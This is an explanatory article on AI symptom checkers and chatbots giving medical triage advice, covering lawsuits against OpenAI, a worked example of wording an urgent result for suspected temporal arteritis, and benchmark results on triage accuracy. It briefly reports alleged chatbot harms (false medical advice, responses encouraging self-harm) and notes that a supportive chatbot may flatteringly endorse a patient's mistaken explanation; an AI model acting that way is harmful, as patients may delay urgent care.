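OpenAI's general position that its products support medical care and do not replace it could help its defence. The plaintiffs can reply that a dosing schedule is treatment, whatever the company calls it. But laws on medical licences were written for people, so a court would first have to decide whether a company can practise medicine through software. The Wan family also makes product liability claims, which avoid that question. In such cases, US courts generally ask whether the maker guarded against foreseeable uses and warned of foreseeable dangers, so a stated purpose gives less protection than it does under device law.

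Causation may be harder to prove. Winters would have to show that he would have sought care sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have reduced the harm. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people without a chatbot also tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, so OpenAI could argue that he might have waited anyway. Saved conversations could help either side, since they would record what he told the chatbot and what it answered.

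Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a suit against OpenAI on 14 October. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of breaking the state's consumer fraud law and of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. The alleged harms include false medical advice and responses that encourage violence or self-harm. Seven other states announced or filed suits at about the same time (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A consumer fraud case usually depends on what a company told its customers and what it left out, so Iowa may not have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person.

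In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. In technically complex cases, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person would struggle to prove. A chatbot could be found defective even if its maker never declared it to be a medical device.

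## Writing the result for one patient

Suppose the 68-year-old with a new headache, a tender scalp and jaw pain on chewing lives in England and has just completed a symptom checker. The NHS's *Temporal arteritis* advises anyone who thinks they might have this disease to ask for an urgent GP appointment or contact NHS 111, the health service's advice line. Arthritis UK's *Giant cell arteritis (GCA)*, which uses the disease's other name, tells people with jaw pain while eating to see a doctor straight away. When a GP suspects the disease, the British Society for Rheumatology (2020) recommends that a specialist see the patient on the same working day if possible, and always within three working days.

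The patient needs to be seen quickly because the disease can damage their sight. Mackie, Dejaco and colleagues, in *British Society for Rheumatology guideline on diagnosis and treatment*, explain that most sight loss from the disease happens before steroid treatment or soon after it starts. In one British study they cite, 17% of 271 patients reported irreversible visual loss. The app should therefore tell the patient to see a doctor today, and its makers have to decide how to present that advice on a phone screen.

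### Four versions of the result

A ranked list might look like this:

> Possible causes of your symptoms:
> 1. Tension headache
> 2. Migraine
> 3. Temporal arteritis

The list may well be in the right order, but it contains no advice. A patient who recognises "tension headache" but has never heard of the third condition will probably take a painkiller and wait.

A chatbot might instead write a long answer that covers everything:

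> I'm sorry you're dealing with this. At your age, a tender scalp and jaw pain can be signs of giant cell arteritis, which can affect your sight, so it would be a good idea to have a doctor check this soon. Have you noticed any changes in your vision? You need an ambulance if you have weakness, confusion, trouble speaking or the worst headache of your life. Headaches can also come from tension, migraine, sinus problems or eye strain, and jaw pain often comes from grinding your teeth. Rest, plenty of water and paracetamol may help your headache, and soft food may help your jaw. A headache diary can be useful too.

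Although each sentence is reasonable by itself, the advice that matters comes after home remedies and an ambulance warning that doesn't apply, and the patient could take "soon" to mean next week.

A bare instruction avoids both problems:

> See a doctor today.

This result is easy to understand, but it gives a patient who expected to hear "tension headache" no reason to believe it. The patient also can't tell whether the app has their symptoms right, or what to do if the surgery has no appointments.

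The designed version tries to keep the clarity of the instruction and add only what the patient needs to act on it:

> **See a GP today.** Call your surgery now and ask for an urgent appointment. You told us you have a new headache, a sore scalp and jaw pain when you chew. At 68, these can be signs of temporal arteritis, a swelling of the arteries in the head. It can cause blindness, but quick treatment can usually prevent this. **Go to A&E now if your sight changes**, even for a short time. This includes blurred sight, double vision or losing sight in one eye. See a GP today even if the pain gets better. If we have any of your symptoms wrong, change your answers. Most headaches have other causes. We can't give you an exact figure, but temporal arteritis is likely enough to need a check today. We can't feel the arteries in your head or test your blood, but a GP can arrange both. **If you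 can't see a GP today, call 111.** If they can't find you a doctor today, go to A&E.

This is longer than the chatbot's answer, but a patient who reads only the first line will still do the right thing.

### How often chatbots recommend the right next step

Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether a chatbot's answer conveys the right action for what the patient has said so far. They rewrote 500 cases from medical dialogues and patient messages so that the patient gives the facts in one to three stages. In one case, a patient first describes abdominal pain and frequent urination, then adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint when they stand up. At that point the right action is to get care the same day.

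The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 of the cases. The models answered freely, and GPT-5.5 then sorted each answer into one of four actions. The table shows how often, on average, the models recommended the right action, with and without the short instruction to be brief and safe.

| Right next step | Patient's words only | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
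| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The instruction mostly made the models recommend a doctor more often. When they still missed an urgent case, they usually suggested an ordinary appointment, much like the "soon" in the long answer above.

The main score, macro-F1, also penalises a model for recommending an action when that action is wrong. It gives each of the four actions equal weight, however rare. The models scored 31 to 50 out of 100 on the patient's words alone and 47 to 63 with the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest with the instruction, though the differences between the leading models could be due to chance.

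A limit of about 225 words may have affected 14% of the answers to prompts containing only the patient's words, so some models may have lost points because they ran out of space before giving a recommendation. However, no patient read the answers, and GPT-5.5 can find an instruction in the sixth sentence more easily than a person with a bad headache can. The scores could therefore overstate how clear the advice would be to a patient.

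Real patient messages are also hard for models to triage. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six models sort 300 messages from a health website into four levels of care. The best, again Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro-F1 of only 47.5 out of 100, even with 12 worked examples. The messages often left out how long the problem had lasted or how bad it was.

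### Why the designed version has these parts

The action comes first because some readers will stop there, and it has a time limit because "see a doctor" alone leaves the patient to decide how soon to go. The NHS's standard format for such advice is the care card, which, according to its *Decide when and where to get care (care cards)*, helps people understand what care they need, who to contact and how quickly. In the German self-triage trial, Ada's result screen changed people's decisions, but the researchers did not vary the order of its contents, so putting the action first is a sensible but untested inference.

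The three symptoms let the patient check the facts behind the advice. Some are much stronger evidence of the disease than others. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues, 2020) pooled 68 studies of people whom doctors suspected of having the disease, and found likelihood ratios of 4.90 for jaw pain on chewing, 1.85 for a tender scalp and only 1.33 for headache. If the screen has room for only one reason, it should be the jaw pain. Experiments suggest that explanations also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, so the reasons given here are facts the patient can confirm or deny.

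The likelihood is the hardest part to write, because numbers are usually clearer than words but nobody has a reliable number for this patient. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 1% of 68-year-olds with a new headache have the disease. If the likelihood ratios for scalp and jaw symptoms apply and the two symptoms are independent, having both raises the chance to about 8%. If the starting figure is instead 30.5%, the share of patients in the pooled studies who had the disease, the chance rises to 80%. That is surely too high for someone at home, because most of those patients came from specialist hospitals. Both results are far above the 2% threshold for prompt care in the earlier example, so the advice is firm despite the uncertainty about the number. If an app's makers had followed up enough similar users, they could replace the vague sentence with a count out of 100.

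The patient can learn from the statement about arteries and blood tests what a visit would add. General disclaimers do little to change behaviour. Naming a specific gap in the assessment might do more, but this is untested.

The advice on where to go comes last because it matters only if the first line fails. Suggesting 111 and then A&E follows advice from the NHS and Arthritis UK. The Portuguese study of Ada, with its booking buttons, weakly supports making the next step easy.

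Nobody has tested how the whole designed version affects patients' decisions. A trial could randomly assign people with real symptoms to one of the four versions and record who contacts a doctor that day. Some results would need to include wrong advice, because if all the advice were right, a format that persuades everyone would look excellent.

### Safety-netting advice

The lines about changes in sight and pain are safety-netting advice, which tells a patient what to watch for, over what period, and what to do if it happens. The British GP Roger Neighbour described the idea in 1987 as three questions for doctors to ask themselves. The first is "If I'm right, what do I expect to happen?" (quoted in Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022, *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*). The other two are how the doctor would know if they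 were wrong, and what they would do then.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents and made 15 recommendations. They advise doctors to describe how the illness will probably develop, name specific warning signs, explain the reasons for the plan and give patients something to look at later. They also advise doctors to invite patients to come back even with the same symptoms, because some people fear seeming to waste the doctor's time. The evidence is mostly about what patients and doctors find helpful. Of the 64 research articles in the review, 36 were qualitative and only two were randomised trials.

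Doctors often don't tell patients when to act on their advice. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) analysed 96 recorded calls with GPs in south-west England. They found 93 pieces of safety-netting advice, nearly all in the form "if X happens, do Y", but 60 did not specify when to act. Of 55 patients who had received such advice, 38 remembered getting some, but 13 of 35 who had received none also thought they had, so patients' memories of what the doctor told them are unreliable.

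Only four of the 96 calls led to written advice. A symptom checker does better here because the patient can reread the result. But a GP can hear doubt in the patient's voice and ask what they have understood, which a static screen can't do. A chatbot could ask the patient to repeat the plan in their own words.

The warning signs also need to be specific. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, some doctors told an imaginary chest-pain patient only to return if the pain came back. Others told the patient to call an ambulance for severe pain lasting more than ten minutes, with sweating and pain spreading to the arms. But advice can be too detailed, and one piece that Edwards and colleagues recorded listed 13 things to look out for.

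The designed version mentions only changes in sight, not stroke, which 1% of the patients had in the study that Mackie and colleagues cite. A more cautious maker might include stroke, though this would make the warning longer. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *Giant Cell Arteritis (Temporal Arteritis)*, a leaflet for patients already on treatment, shows how to handle two levels of urgency. It tells patients to go to an eye emergency department immediately if they have new sight problems, and to see a GP within 24 hours if they have a new headache or jaw pain.

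Safety-netting, or advice about which symptoms to watch for, can't replace the visit for this patient. Watching and waiting is safe when a warning sign appears before the damage, as when a rash spreads slowly. With temporal arteritis, the warning sign may be permanent loss of sight, which is the damage the advice was meant to prevent.

### Warmth, explanation and length

People want more from a result than an instruction on what to do. The 11 people Woodcock and colleagues interviewed before designing their chatbot videos expected information about the disease and safety-netting advice at the end, as in an ordinary consultation.

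*Beyond Self-diagnosis* (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) examines how a chatbot-based symptom checker should respond. The researchers interviewed users, who cared about emotional support, explanations of medical information and efficiency. They then tested designs based on these needs in an experiment. Their chatbot used friendly greetings and caring language, gave the reason for each question and summarised the user's symptoms to explain its diagnosis. Emotional support and explanations affected how people perceived and experienced the chatbot, but the effects depended on the context.

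For the headache patient, efficiency conflicts with the other two needs, because an opening line of sympathy or a full account of the disease pushes the recommended action down the screen. The designed version therefore explains the disease in two sentences after the action, and the only reassurance it offers is that treatment usually works.

Friendliness may also improve users' opinions of a chatbot more than it improves their health. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 people. Skills such as empathy, small talk and explanation raised users' opinions of a chatbot by 0.45 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect on health outcomes was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.50, so there may be no effect. Few of the experiments measured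 health outcomes, and participants were about 30 years old on average.

### Plain language

Many readers find health information hard to understand. Hua and colleagues cite a national assessment, published in 2006, in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy and only 12% were proficient. The American Medical Association has long recommended writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12). The NHS aims for a reading age of 9 to 11 where it can.

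Writers often check this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"See a GP today" has four words and six syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 3.7, suitable for a child of eight or nine. "You may have GCA" has the same counts and therefore the same grade, but hardly any patient knows what GCA is. Writers can use the formula to find long sentences, but they need to test the text with readers to find words that patients don't understand.

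Plain language can include some medical terms. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients wanted simple wording, but not at the expense of technical information that could help them understand. The designed version keeps "temporal arteritis" because the patient can repeat it to a receptionist, and explains it immediately. It replaces the doctors' term "jaw claudication" with "jaw pain when you chew".

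### Low literacy, other languages and health anxiety

The review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues supports using pictures, audio or video, and colour coding for people who struggle to read. An app could read the result aloud and show a picture of a telephone next to "today" and a hospital next to "now". Colour should only reinforce the words, since some people can't tell red from green.

There is much less evidence on other languages. Edwards and colleagues excluded patients who could not consult in English, and ethnicity was the least explored patient characteristic in the safety-netting review. Literal translation is risky even for a short result. The Spanish name for the disease is *arteritis temporal*, and *temporal* also means "temporary", so a patient could think the problem will pass. Native speakers should test the translation, and the app could add a sentence in English for the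 patient to show at the surgery.

A person with high health anxiety may read only the word "blindness". The designed version includes it because it is the main reason to go today, even though leaving it out would be kinder for a moment. It mentions the danger once and immediately explains what treatment can do. It also gives the patient one thing to watch for instead of a page of rare diseases. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that information from an organisation patients trusted kept them from searching the internet and becoming more anxious, so a link to the NHS page might help. None of these adaptations is supported by evidence from symptom checker users deciding whether to seek care.

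### When the patient replies

**"The jaw pain has gone."** The result listed jaw pain as a reason for the advice, so the patient may reasonably think the advice no longer applies. If the app changed the answer to "no jaw pain", its estimate would drop from 8% to about 1%, below the threshold for prompt care. This assumes the invented starting chance of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 0.68 for not having jaw pain. But a doctor would still count the earlier pain as part of the illness, since it may have stopped because the patient switched to soup. The app should keep both the symptom and the advice, and explain that the disease can threaten sight even when the pain eases.

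If the patient pressed the wrong button and never had pain on chewing, the app should recalculate. Even then, the absence of this symptom is weak reassurance, since van der Geest and colleagues found that only about 38% of people with the disease have pain on chewing.

A patient may say, "Just tell me what it is." Refusing would annoy the patient and send them to a search engine. A list of conditions alone would answer the question but leave out the danger. A better reply is, "It could be a tension headache, migraine or temporal arteritis. We can't tell which from here, and temporal arteritis needs to be checked for today." This answers the question and keeps the action to half a sentence. The young cancer survivors interviewed for *Exploring young adult cancer survivors' perspectives on generative AI chatbots* similarly wanted help judging how serious a symptom was, but wanted the final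 say on whether to seek care.

**"I can't afford a visit."** A GP appointment in England is free, so suppose the patient lives in the United States and has no insurance. The app should keep the time limit and change where it sends the patient. A higher cost can justify waiting in the threshold calculation, but if the app quietly changed "today" to "this week", the patient couldn't weigh the danger against the cost. A community health centre may charge according to income, and a nurse on a free phone line may find an appointment. Nearly all American hospitals with an emergency department must examine anyone who asks for emergency care, even if they can't pay, though the hospital can bill them afterwards. The app should mention the bill, because a patient who discovers it later may not go next time.

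Some patients will answer the advice with "It's just stress." Doctors often meet this kind of resistance. In the calls that Edwards and colleagues studied, patients resisted or sidestepped about a quarter of the safety-netting advice, for example by saying they would try to sort the problem out themselves. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend acknowledging that patients know their own health best. A chatbot trained to be supportive will readily do so, but it may also endorse the patient's explanation. "You know your body, and stress is a common cause of headaches" is true, but a patient could easily read that and go to bed instead of seeking care. The reply should accept what is plausible and then repeat the advice: "Stress may be part of this, but it doesn't remove the risk to your sight. Please see a GP today."
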